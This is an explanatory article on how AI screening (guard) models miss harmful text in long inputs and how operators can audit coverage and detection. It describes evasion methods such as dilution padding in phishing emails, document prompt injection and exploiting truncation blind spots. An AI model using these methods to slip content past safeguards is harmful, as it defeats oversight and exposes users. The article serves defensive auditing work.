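# Attacks that exploit how screening models handle long inputs, and the defences against them

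## How a screening model and a main model can read the same request differently

A screening model, also called a guard model or guardrail, is an AI model that labels text safe or unsafe before the text goes any further. Companies that run chat assistants, search tools and email products place one in front of a larger model, the main model, which does the work the user asked for. The screening model can check the user's request, the main model's answer, or both. This arrangement relies on the two models taking in the same text and interpreting it in roughly the same way. That is a fair assumption for a request of a few sentences, but it often fails for one of many thousand words, and someone who wants the main model to act on harmful text can exploit the difference.

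### The path of one request

Suppose a user uploads a 20,000-word report to an assistant and asks for a one-page summary. The service combines the instruction and the report into a single input and sends it to the screening model. If the screening model labels the input "safe", the service passes it to the main model, which reads all of it and writes the summary. If the label is "unsafe", the service refuses the request or sends it for a more careful check.

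Both models read text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Google Cloud's documentation for its screening service, Model Armor, puts a token at about four characters, which makes the report roughly 30,000 tokens long. Two models may divide the same text differently, so a limit in one model's tokens is only approximately the same limit for another. Each model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, and the two windows can differ greatly in size. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, an open-source screening model, has a window of 512 tokens. It would need about sixty passes to read the report, and Meta advises developers to split longer prompts and scan the pieces in parallel. If a service skipped this step and sent only the first 512 tokens to the screening model, its coverage, the share of the text sent to the main model that the screening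 model has also read, would be less than 2%.

Many screening models produce a score, and the operator sets a decision threshold at or above which an input counts as unsafe. OpenAI documents such a check for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to override a model's safety rules. The check returns a confidence between 0 and 1. In the documented example, the threshold is 0.7 and the input scores 0.85, so the service would flag it.

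Two rates describe how well a screening model's threshold works. Unsafe recall is the share of harmful inputs that the model labels unsafe, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it labels unsafe. Lowering the threshold raises both. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), a study of how screening models cope with long text, shows this with Qwen3Guard, which has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. On inputs of about 256 words, counting "controversial" as unsafe gave an unsafe recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 15%. Counting it as safe gave 56.5% and just under 4%.

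If a service received 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, the strict reading would catch 88 of the harmful requests and block about 1,500 harmless ones. The loose reading would catch 56 or 57 and block about 360. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, because some of the study's test sets were designed to provoke them. Even so, an operator cannot simply lower the threshold until harmful long inputs stop getting through, because that would also block more harmless requests.

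### Why the screening model is the smaller one

Every request goes through the screening model, including the great majority that are harmless, and the user waits while it runs. *PGuard* (2026), which proposes a design that needs less computation, acknowledges that separate screening models can detect harmful text accurately but lists the extra computation as a drawback. Screening takes even more computation when a service shows its answer word by word, because a check that runs only at the end comes after the user has read the text. The screening model therefore has to run repeatedly while the answer is being written. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) also lists delay as a drawback, along with a loss of usefulness as screening gets stricter. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) attributes the light design and small token budgets of typical screening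 models to concerns about delay and cost.

Smaller screening models need far less computation. The screening models that Chen and colleagues tested have between 4 and 20 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, while Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million. Computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter screening model does about ninety times as much work per token as the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. Meta suggests the 22-million version for developers who have little computing power and deal only with English, and says it stops slightly fewer attacks.

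Some operators use a cascade to avoid choosing between a lightweight classifier and a more capable model. The classifier decides the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to the more capable model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work on object detection, in which a lightweight first layer rejected most of the negative examples and left the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones. Long inputs expose a weakness in this design, because the classifier escalates a request only if its result is uncertain. If it never read the harmful passage, or gave it almost no weight, the request looks like a clear case and the more capable model never receives it.

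### Who the attacker may be

Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, a screening service for text going into language models, classifies attacks by who wrote them. In a user prompt attack, the person typing tries to get the model to break its rules. In a document attack, a third party plants instructions in an email or file that a user then unknowingly submits. For example, someone who uploads a 20,000-word report may not know that page 30 contains a paragraph addressed to the assistant. Prompt injection is security researchers' term for text added to an input to make a model do something unintended.

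IT Brew, a trade publication, reported in July 2025 that researchers had demonstrated a document attack in which text hidden in an email made a summarising tool produce a false security alert. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on 7 October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions and were designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them.

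A user who attacks the system controls the whole request, including its length and order, and can try again after a refusal. An attacker who writes a document, such as a web page or an email, controls only that document, not what the service puts around it, and may never learn how the screening model classified it. But the document can escape screening if the assistant opens it halfway through a task and the check covered only the user's typed question. An operator therefore has to count retrieved documents when working out coverage, and cannot treat length as a sign of bad intent, since contracts and meeting transcripts are long for ordinary reasons.

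### Three different failures

When a harmful passage gets past the screening model and the main model acts on it, one of three things has usually gone wrong, and each needs a different fix.

**The screening model never reads the passage.** This may happen because an input that exceeds a limit is cut short (truncation), or because of how a developer connected the parts. Drupal's *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report for the AI module of a widely used website system, describes two plugins that received the whole conversation but inspected only its final message. A user could ask for something the rules forbade, then add a harmless remark, and the plugins would check only the remark. They could judge it correctly and still miss the forbidden request. A more capable screening model would not help, because it would still receive only the final message.

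**The screening model reads a harmful passage but gives it too little weight.** Dilution means that a harmful passage gets less weight as the harmless text around it grows. Chen and colleagues placed short harmful passages in neutral text from Wikipedia and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 15 configurations, counting the strict and loose readings of a model separately. Between the shortest and the longest inputs, the share of harmful inputs that the models caught (unsafe recall) fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless inputs that they correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points. Most of the models had therefore drifted towards answering "safe" rather than become erratic.

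kNNGuard, a very different kind of detector that judges an input by its closeness to a stored bank of examples, shows a similar decline. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested it on a standard set of harmful and harmless content, using a measure on which 1 means the detector always ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. kNNGuard scored 0.742 on inputs of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 on inputs of more than 1,000. A thousand tokens is only a few pages of text, so the problem starts with prompts much shorter than a book.

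**The screening model cannot understand the passage, although the main model can.** Microsoft trains and tests Prompt Shields on eight languages and warns that its quality may vary in others, while a large main model may answer fluently in many more. Specialist subjects cause the same problem. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on screening models trained on written rules about permitted and forbidden content, reports a false positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from a general-knowledge test and 26.05% on those from a much harder test. The paper attributes the difference to the classifier's limited grasp of technical material, and larger classifiers generally did better.

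Those errors are harmless questions that the classifier blocked, so they are indirect evidence about harmful ones it might miss. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a more severe theoretical limit, which is that someone can build a main model for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof is about specially constructed models and does not measure any product.

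This last failure does not depend on input length, because a passage that a screening model cannot interpret on its own is no clearer inside a long report. An operator can therefore tell misunderstanding from dilution by running the same passage through the screening model alone. If the label changes from safe to unsafe, the surrounding text had diluted the passage.

Chen and colleagues did something close to this with six models, on inputs of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 words. The models caught 47.8% of the harmful inputs when the full text was visible, and 70.2% when the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage and the fixed wording of the prompt template. The surrounding text therefore accounted for about 22 percentage points of the missed harm, but about 30% of the harmful inputs went undetected even without it. Some of these remaining misses must come from disputable labels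 in the test sets, which mix toxic remarks with dangerous requests, but much of it is harm that these models would also miss in a short prompt, so a fix aimed only at length would not help them catch it.

### Where the blind spot lies

Harmful text can escape screening at the beginning or the end of a long input, depending on which part the service leaves unread. OpenAI's jailbreak check analyses up to the last ten turns of a conversation unless the developer changes the setting, so it doesn't read the opening of a longer conversation. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* describes a set-up in which the guardrail assesses only the most recent message, so the earlier ones go unread. A service that keeps the start of an over-long input and drops the rest leaves the end unread.

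The pattern is different again when the screening model reads the whole input. Chen and colleagues placed the harmful passage at five positions and found that, on average, the models detected it worst in the middle, and often best at the beginning.

The location of the blind spot depends on how a service feeds input to its screening model. Two companies could run the same model with the same threshold and have blind spots at opposite ends of the input. An auditor who tests only the position used in a published attack may clear a service whose blind spot is elsewhere.

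### What companies have seen so far

Most of the numbers above come from laboratory tests. The best source of evidence that attackers try to dilute harmful messages in real attacks is email security, where AI models already sort large volumes of hostile text. On 5 May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott, a machine-learning researcher and a threat detection engineer at Sublime Security, described phishing emails padded with harmless text that a human reader couldn't see. A fake cloud storage notice contained copy from a genuine Adidas newsletter, and a fake health insurance announcement contained dialogue from a romance novel. The padding, which contained no instructions to any model, was apparently meant to make the whole message resemble ordinary mail so that an AI-based filter would label it harmless.

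Sublime's system caught both. Bertiger and Wescott answer "It depends" when they consider whether the tactic works, because rich enough padding could tip a verdict if the other signs of fraud were weak. Wescott was more definite with IT Brew, saying "We did not see it work," though he could imagine a situation in which it would. He had first noticed the tactic about three months earlier and had seen a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview. In June, his colleagues Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attacks of this kind made up almost all the prompt injection the company was seeing in real mail.

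These reports show that attackers are trying dilution, but they are weaker evidence on whether it succeeds. Sublime sells the product that caught the emails, and a padded email that completely fooled its filter would be least likely to appear in its records. The emails also differ from the summarising assistant's case, where the danger is that the main model reads more than the filter. Here the filter reads more than the target, a person who sees the fraudulent notice but none of the padding.

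According to Bertiger and Wescott, the system made the first detection because it picked up brand impersonation, urgent wording, suspicious links and a sender who had never written before. These reasons are useful to anyone who runs an assistant because padding the body of an email does not change who sent it or where its links lead. Wescott advised IT Brew's readers to treat detection by a language model as one of several layers of security.

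## Finding out how much of a request the screening model reads

An operator can work out coverage from the service's configuration and logs before running any detection test. The calculation needs one real request, preferably a long one, with records of the text that reached the main model and the text that the screening model processed.

### Comparing what the two models receive

The first step is to list the parts of the final request, exactly as the application sent it to the main model. A 20,000-token request might contain a 900-token system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and 5,100 tokens from earlier turns of the conversation. The application might also have added 8,000 tokens of retrieved documents, 2,000 tokens of tool results (text from other software, such as a web search or a calendar) and 3,800 tokens from an attachment. The user's latest message would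 account for the remaining 200.

The next step is to mark the parts that the screening model also received. Its coverage is the number of tokens it read divided by the number the main model read. If it received only the latest message, coverage is 200 / 20,000, or 1%. A screening model with a larger context window would not raise this figure, because nothing was truncated.

An operator can reasonably leave the system prompt out of the sum if it contains only their own words. However, an example in Microsoft's guide to embedding documents puts the text of an email inside the system message. Sorting the parts by who wrote them is therefore safer than sorting them by the labels the application gives them.

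Default settings often determine which parts of a request the screening model receives. According to the same guide in June 2026, Microsoft's Foundry (classic) platform runs its checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on the latest user message. The check for instructions planted in documents is optional, and developers have to put markers around each document to use it. Microsoft also lets operators choose where Prompt Shields runs, so an auditor should confirm that they selected tool results as well as user input.

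Gateways, which pass traffic between an application and an AI service, have their own screening settings. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway component that screens only inputs by default and has a separate setting for which parts of the conversation it sends for screening.

AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) suggests that developers can check a user's question before the application retrieves any documents. If a service does this, an auditor should look for a second check after retrieval, because the first can't cover the retrieved documents.

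According to AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* reference page, the screening call returns the number of text characters "guarded" and a total. These figures are useful but easy to misread, because the call can count only the text that the application sent to it. An application that sent just the 200-token message could get back a figure of 100% when true coverage was 1%. AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* defines the total only vaguely, so the operator should take the denominator from the main model's log instead.

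### What happens to input over the limit

Now suppose the operator corrects the configuration, so the application sends all 20,000 tokens to the screening model. The model has a 512-token window, and a harmful passage occupies tokens 1,000 to 1,050, among the earlier turns. For simplicity, assume that both models divide the text into the same tokens and that the whole window is available for it. The result depends on how the service handles input over the limit.

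| Policy | What the screening model reads | What the main model reads unscreened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the beginning | Tokens 1 to 512 | Tokens 513 to 20,000, including the passage |
| Keep the end | Tokens 19,489 to 20,000 | Tokens 1 to 19,488, including the passage |
| Cut into windows | All 20,000 tokens, in 40 pieces | Nothing |
| Reject | Nothing | Nothing, because the request stops there |
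| Pass unscreened | Nothing | All 20,000 tokens, including the passage |

Keeping 512 tokens from either end, or 256 from each, covers 2.56% of the 20,000-token request and misses the passage. If the passage were equally likely to start at any point, keeping the beginning would capture all of it about 2.3% of the time. But someone who writes the whole request chooses where the passage goes, so an operator should not treat coverage as the chance of catching it.

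Cutting the input into windows raises coverage to 100%, but a window boundary can still split a passage. In this example, the second window ends at token 1,024, so it contains only the first 25 tokens of the harmful passage, and the third window contains the other 26. Because of such splits, services that scan in pieces often make the windows overlap.

Rejecting long inputs keeps unscreened text from reaching the main model, but only if the application stops the request when the screening service rejects it. Rejection also turns away ordinary long documents. Applications rarely pass unscreened text on purpose, but they can do so when the screening call returns an error and they continue anyway, so an auditor should find the code or gateway setting that controls what happens after a failed check.

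Truncation can also happen without anyone choosing it. Before a model runs, a program called a tokenizer turns the text into tokens, and software libraries commonly include an option to cut whatever exceeds the maximum length. With that option on, the model scores only what remains. The application receives an ordinary result, such as "safe", with no error or other sign of the cut, even if the model processed only a fortieth of the text. A developer may have turned the option on because over-long input can otherwise crash the program, or may have inherited it from a library's defaults or example code.

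Hosted services can behave similarly. In June 2025 Google Cloud warned Model Armor customers that going over a filter's limit made detection less accurate, "but no error is returned".

An operator can check for truncation by logging the number of tokens in each request before and after the tokenizer's truncation step. If the second number is exactly 512 for every long request, something is truncating them. The truncation-side setting shows whether the unread text is at the beginning or the end.

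Average coverage per request can be misleading. If the screening model reads all of 99 requests that are 300 tokens long, but only 2.56% of one request that is 20,000 tokens long, average coverage is 99%, even though the screening model read only 61% of all the text sent to the main model. The share of requests with incomplete coverage and the lowest coverage among them are more informative.

### Why limits in different units do not match

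Vendors state their limits in characters, bytes, words or tokens, and the conversions between them depend on the text. Pangea's *AI Guard API Reference*, for example, gives a limit of 10 KB for a text-screening service. In the most common encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and a Japanese character usually takes three, so 10 KB holds about 10,000 characters of English but only 3,300 or so of Japanese. Model Armor's filter for sensitive data has a limit of 0.5 MB, which is about 130,000 tokens of English, and Google Cloud warns that the number of tokens varies in other languages.

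Two limits given in tokens may not be comparable either. When Lakera (2023) introduced a limit of 8,191 tokens for its screening service, it counted them with OpenAI's standard tokenizer, so an operator's own count may differ. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, which describes a tool for checking answers against source documents, gives a limit of 4,096 tokens but defines a token as a word. In English, 4,096 words is usually much longer than 4,096 ordinary tokens.

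Four characters per token is good enough for a first estimate, but too rough to determine whether an input near the limit fits. Computer code, long numbers and many languages other than English can need more tokens for the same number of characters. To check a limit, an operator should count in the vendor's unit with the vendor's tokenizer. Coverage is easier to measure in characters of the original text, because both models start from the same characters. Dividing one model's token count by the other's can give a misleading percentage.

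Some services also change the text before they check it. In its guide to embedding documents, Microsoft asks developers to escape document text, which can turn one accented letter into a six-character code. An optional Microsoft feature called Spotlighting rewrites documents in base-64 so that the main model treats them as less trustworthy. This encoding makes documents about a third longer, and Microsoft warns that it can push large ones over input size limits. A document that fitted when the application measured it may therefore be too long by the time a model receives it.

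The screening model's window has to hold more than the user's text. Many screening models are language models that need a chat template, the fixed wording and markers around the text to be checked. A template may include instructions, a list of forbidden subjects and a request for a one-word verdict. If it took up 112 tokens of a 512-token window, 400 would be left for the request. Keeping only the beginning or the end of the 20,000-token request would then cover 2% of it, and scanning all of it would take 50 windows instead of 40. A simple classifier with no written instructions may need only a few extra tokens.

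The order of these steps also matters. If the software adds the template before truncating, it may cut off part of the template. It could delete the final request for a verdict if it keeps the beginning of the text, or the list of forbidden subjects if it keeps the end. The operator can check for this by converting the exact token sequence that enters the screening model back into text and reading it.

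### Documented limits of four products

The documented limits of four widely available products differ by a factor of more than 100. The documentation omits some details an auditor needs, so the table also shows what remains unclear.

| Product | Input limit | Behaviour over the limit | What remains unclear | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | Meta recommends splitting the text and scanning the pieces in parallel | The result for unsplit text, which depends on the operator's software | Meta, 24 August 2026 |
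| Google Model Armor | 65,536 tokens for the prompt injection and jailbreak, responsible AI and child sexual abuse material filters | The filter reports any match it finds; otherwise it reports that it skipped detection | Which part of an over-limit text the filters read | Google Cloud, 23 November 2026 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters for the prompt, and 10,000 in total for up to five documents | Error | Whether the version built into Foundry has the same limit | Microsoft, December 2025 (limits); Microsoft, 22 May 2026 (error) |
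| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | No maximum text length in the API reference | The reference lists a general error for invalid input | The maximum length, and whether exceeding it causes that error | AWS, 29 July 2026 |

The 20,000-token request is about 80,000 characters long by the rule of thumb. It would fit within Model Armor's limit. Prompt Shields would need at least eight calls if the application submitted all of it as user prompts, and Prompt Guard 2 would need at least 40 passes.

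Operators using Model Armor have to handle three possible filter results. A filter returns a match if it finds one. Otherwise, it returns "no match found" for text within the limit and "execution skipped" for text over it. An application that blocks only matches will therefore let through over-limit requests marked "execution skipped", even though the check was incomplete.

Google Cloud states some other limits more precisely. Model Armor scans only the first 256 web addresses in a prompt or response, and it does not scan files or images larger than 4 MB. It has no token limit when it checks text in real-time streaming mode, but the usual limits apply when the service buffers the stream.

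Operators write exclusion rules to suppress false alarms, but Model Armor applies them only to the first 130,000 tokens of an input. If a longer input produces a match that the rules do not cover in that initial portion, the filter reports "execution skipped" and gives the reason in an accompanying message. An application that treats every skipped check as a pass could therefore let through text that the filter had matched.

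These details have changed quickly. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record a limit of 2,000 tokens for all filters on 28 May 2025. On 28 July 2025, Google raised the limit to 10,000 for the prompt injection and jailbreak filter, and added a separate result for text that exceeded the limit but in which the filters found nothing. It raised the limit again, to 65,536, on 25 August 2026, though Google Cloud's page of limits still listed 10,000 that day. The 20,000-token request was too long for the filter in July 2026 but well within its limit by September, so an audit from the summer would now give the wrong answer.

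The 10,000-character limit for Prompt Shields comes from Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. In December 2025 that page still labelled the feature a preview and described changes planned for 2024, so its text may be older than its date suggests. Microsoft's newer page on Prompt Shields associates over-long text with a "400 Bad Request" error but refers readers elsewhere for the limit. The older figure has some outside support, since TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that connects to Prompt Shields, still gave the limit as 10,000 characters per request in August 2026.

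An error is easier to notice than silent truncation, but the application determines what happens to the request next. An operator who uses Prompt Shields should find out whether the application blocks a request after a "400" response, splits it and tries again, or sends it to the main model anyway.

**Bedrock Guardrails.** AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) gives a maximum of 50 calls per second, and up to 200 "text units" per second for some filters. These figures limit how quickly a customer can send text. They don't show how long a single input can be, or what happens to one that is too long. To find out, the operator can look up the account's quotas, then send harmless text of increasing length through their own guardrail and record any errors alongside the "guarded" and total character counts.

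**Limits in the operator's own installation.** The limit in force may be lower than the one a vendor advertises. Arthur's *July 31, 2025* (2025), release notes for a screening product called Shield, lists an increase in the toxicity classifier's limit from 1,200 tokens to 8,000. Customers who ran Shield on their own computers also had to change a configuration value. Someone who installed the update but kept the old value could have read the notes and assumed a limit more than six times too high. The notes also describe a fix to the user interface, which had not displayed the status of skipped checks correctly. An auditor should therefore take the result of each check from the raw response instead of a dashboard.

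## Measuring detection by length and position

With full coverage, the screening model receives the harmful passage but may still mislabel it. To test for this, an operator can put the same labelled passages into harmless text of different lengths, run every version through their own screening model and compare the results.

### Building a controlled test

The test needs short samples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and harmless text to put around them, called filler. To place a 100-word harmful sample a quarter of the way through an 8,192-word input, the tester puts 2,023 words of filler before it and 6,069 after it. The input keeps the label "harmful" because the main model could still act on the sample. The tester does the same with harmless samples to check whether the screening model flags long inputs merely for being long.

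Comparing ready-made short prompts with ready-made long ones is easier, but the result is hard to interpret. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested screening products on several collections of attacks, one of which consisted of long prompts. It measured performance with F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines recall with the share of flagged inputs that were harmful. Llama Guard scored 0.897 on one of the other collections and 0.494 on the long prompts, while Microsoft's Azure service rose from 0.010 to 0.773. Length alone can't explain both results, because the collections also contained different attacks. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose own product scored 1.000 on the long prompts.

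Filler needs checking too, since a harmful sentence in it would make the label wrong. Chen and colleagues took their filler from 500,000 English Wikipedia articles, cut the text into chunks of up to 2,048 characters and discarded every chunk that any of several screening models labelled unsafe. This protects the labels but removes the harmless passages most likely to cause false positives, such as those about wars or drugs. The test may therefore understate the false positive rate on ordinary documents. An operator can measure that rate separately on unfiltered documents from their own service.

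The filler should also read like the documents the service handles. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) added up to 600 characters of text to attacks and found that a coherent, harmless document lowered a detector's score, while meaningless padding of the same length raised it. A tester who used random characters could therefore conclude that long inputs were easier to screen. The filler's topic has a smaller effect. In Chen and colleagues' tests, average recall was 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points higher when the filler was about the same subject as the harmful passage than when it was chosen at random.

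Format can change how models rank. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of detectors for instructions planted in web pages, gave models the same pages in different formats. The top two detectors stayed the same, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ranked third on HTML and seventh on Markdown, a simpler text format. Operators should test detectors on the format their application sends.

Another risk is that the harmful samples differ from the harmless ones in some irrelevant way. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) describes this mistake in an earlier version of its own benchmark, which tested whether AI monitors could spot one customer's data in another customer's session. In 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could have done well by favouring smaller numbers. Two advanced language models had checked and approved the benchmark. A simple count exposed the problem,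 and correcting it invalidated three of Xu's findings. For a length test, the equivalent check is to compare the lengths, sources and subjects of the harmful and harmless samples before running the test.

### Recall at different lengths

Chen and colleagues' LongGuard study is the most detailed test of this kind so far. They built 30,400 inputs from samples in 17 existing safety benchmarks, including user prompts and AI models' answers. The inputs come in eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, with 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless inputs at each length.

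The table gives results for five of the 15 screening-model configurations. The false positive rates include answers that the researchers' software could not interpret as "safe" or "unsafe", which the table lists as unreadable.

| Screening model | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At 4,096 | At 16,384 | At 32,768 | False positive rate, 256 → 32,768 words | Unreadable answers at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
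| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 18.9% → 20.1% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 32.8% → 22.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 15.3% → 4.8% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 7.9% → 1.8% | 0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16.3% → 43.1% | 39.7% |

On short inputs, WildGuard looks slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. At 4,096 words, an ordinary length for a report or contract, WildGuard detects about one in seven harmful inputs, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard detects four in five. An operator who chose between them using a standard short-text benchmark could easily pick the one that does much worse on long inputs.

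Across all 15 configurations, average recall was 73.1% at 256 words, 43.8% at 4,096 and 23.0% at 32,768. More than half of the 50-point fall happened by 4,096 words, so a test that started at 10,000 words would miss most of it. The average dropped at every step, and Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, but a few models recovered slightly at the longest lengths. NemotronGuardV2-8B, for example, rose from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768.

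In Chen and colleagues' results for each model, the average false positive rate fell by 1.3 points, although their summary gives a rise of the same size. The rate fell in 11 of the 15 configurations, by about 8 points on average, as the models labelled more inputs safe, whether harmful or not. It rose in the other four, all of which produced many unreadable answers. In the extreme case, ShieldGemma-9B labelled every input safe at 16,384 words and above, so it had no false positives but caught no harmful inputs. An operator who judged it by user complaints would not notice this failure.

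An average over several models can hide poor detection by some of them on long inputs. Xu tested seven monitors on sessions of different lengths, and the overall average did not reveal that two of them were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six models with other kinds of filler. Between 256 and 32,768 words, average recall fell from 68.7% to 27.3% in real chat conversations, from 83.7% to 49.0% in computer code and from 71.7% to 38.7% in Chinese Wikipedia text. The decline therefore extends beyond English encyclopaedia articles. The exact figures are less certain than the main results because this test had only about 50 harmful passages per length for each type of filler.

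### Recall at different positions

The five positions in the main test were the beginning of the input, 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and the end. On user prompts, average recall was higher at the two ends than at the three inner positions, by 6.7 points in 256-word inputs and 30.9 points in 16,384-word inputs.

When the models screened AI-written answers, the gap grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points over the same range, but only the beginning kept its advantage. Recall at the end fell to about the level of the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that screening models look for instructions at both ends of a user's message but judge an answer mainly by its opening. Their position results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

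At 32,768 words, the end of a prompt also lost most of its advantage, with recall there falling to 31.3% from 55.5% at 16,384 words. The gap between the ends and the middle, averaged over prompts and answers, narrowed from 24.4 to 17.1 points, but this was because the ends got worse. Cutting off the end of the input would produce a similar fall, so testers should rule out truncation before attributing the fall to the model.

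The test also gives the ends more weight than ordinary documents would. Two of the five positions are at the ends, where detection is best, but a passage placed at random in a 50-page file would almost never fall in the first or last paragraph. If the five positions are equally common, a gap of 30.9 points between the end and inner positions means that recall at the inner positions is about 12 points below the overall average. An auditor should therefore report recall at the worst position as well as the average, especially for a service where the attacker writes the whole request.

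At 8,192 and 16,384 words, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard had small gaps between positions because they still detected the passage well wherever it was. WildGuard and ShieldGemma also had small gaps, but because they missed nearly everything at every position. Three other models had gaps of about 38 to 44 points.

### Answers that the software cannot read

A language model used for screening has to answer in a fixed form, such as the single word "unsafe". On long inputs it may write something else, leaving the application with no label to act on. Four of the 15 configurations failed to answer in the required form on 6.5% to 39.7% of the longest inputs.

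Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable answer as wrong, so it was a miss if the input was harmful and a false alarm if it was harmless. A real application might either block a request with no readable label or let it through. At 32,768 words, WildGuard correctly passed all but 689 of the 1,600 harmless inputs, so at least 820 of its about 1,509 unreadable answers must have come from the 2,200 harmful inputs. An application that blocked every request with an unreadable answer would therefore have stopped at least 37% of the harmful inputs, along with 43% of the harmless ones, while one that let those requests through would have stopped 0.1% of the harmful inputs.

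A low score can also come almost entirely from unreadable answers. YuFeng-XGuard-8B caught only 10.6% of a separate set of 320 long attack prompts, but 88.1% of its answers were unreadable. A different output format or a stricter way of reading the label might fix much of that, even if the model got no better at recognising harm.

Researchers treat these answers in different ways, which makes published figures hard to compare. Xu does not score a group of tests if fewer than half of the answers are readable. One of the *BrowseSafe++* rankings covers only the pages that a model answered, so a model that often fails to answer can still rank highly.

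The same problem affects tests of main models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that 13 models followed planted instructions less often when they read a web page's HTML code than its plain text. Part of this difference came from models failing to answer, because the HTML pages were too long for some models' context windows. Errors ended 20.3% of the HTML tests, compared with 0.7% of the plain-text tests.

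An operator should therefore count "safe", "unsafe" and unreadable outcomes separately for every length and position. They can then calculate recall under their own application's policy.

### Words, tokens and context windows

LongGuard measures length in words, while context windows are measured in tokens. At the earlier ratio of 20,000 words to 30,000 tokens, the longest inputs contain about 49,000 tokens, which is more than some of the models were built to read. ShieldGemma-9B is based on Google's Gemma 2, which has a window of 8,192 tokens, so its test inputs of 8,192 words or more exceeded that window. WildGuard is based on a version of Mistral 7B with a window of 32,768 tokens, which only the longest inputs exceed. Chen and colleagues mention a setting that extends the range of PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard fourfold, so the longest inputs probably exceeded the standard range of those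 models too.

The overruns make the results at 32,768 words harder to interpret, but they don't explain the overall decline. An input of 4,096 words is about 6,100 tokens, which fits in all of these windows, yet recall at that length had already fallen to 6.7% for ShieldGemma and 13.7% for WildGuard. LlamaGuard3-8B is based on Llama 3.1, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, but it caught only 14.5% of harmful passages in inputs less than half that long.

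Anyone repeating the test should record the token count of every input, including the chat template, and mark where each model's context window ends. Results beyond that point show what happens when a service sends too much text, but they are weak evidence of how well the model reads long text that fits.

### From synthetic samples to real files

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis rests mainly on synthetic inputs. Each one places a complete harmful sample between passages of unrelated text or text that only shares its subject. An attacker might write a passage to fit its surroundings, which could make it harder to detect. But some samples may matter less in context, since a toxic remark in an encyclopaedia article could be a quotation. The test also doesn't measure whether a main model would have acted on the passages the screening model missed.

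Running matching tests on synthetic and real documents can reduce this uncertainty. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompt injection in four settings: academic peer review, CV screening, code review and email summaries. Each setting has a synthetic collection, whose structure the researchers can control, and a real one, which shows whether the result also holds in naturally occurring documents. An operator could do the same with a sample of their customers' files, if they have permission to use them.

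Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), published in April, describes a test of seven language models on 100 small programs that Cloudflare hosted for customers and had confirmed as malicious or abusive. More than half were used for phishing. The models judged different versions of the programs in a total of 18,400 calls.

The models detected 94.1% of unaltered scripts under 100 KB and 100% of those between 100 and 500 KB. They detected about 70% of those between 500 KB and 3 MB, although only 13 scripts were that size. For the 33 scripts over 3 MB, the detection rate was 17.6%, and it ranged from 12% to 18% across the versions Cloudflare tested. The large files typically contained a little malicious code among a lot of legitimate library code.

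The large fall in detection combines two failures. The models' input limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, so none could read all of a file over 3 MB. Cloudflare says that models also missed malicious code that fitted within their limits, but its results by file size don't separate the two failures. The large scripts were also different programs from the small ones and may have been harder to judge at any length. Because all 100 scripts were harmful, the test could not measure a false positive rate.

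These scripts are still useful evidence, because people wrote them to do harm, not to test a screening model. An operator who screens code or attachments should expect large files to be a weak point, and should find out how much of each file the model reads before trying to improve the model.

### How many samples a test needs

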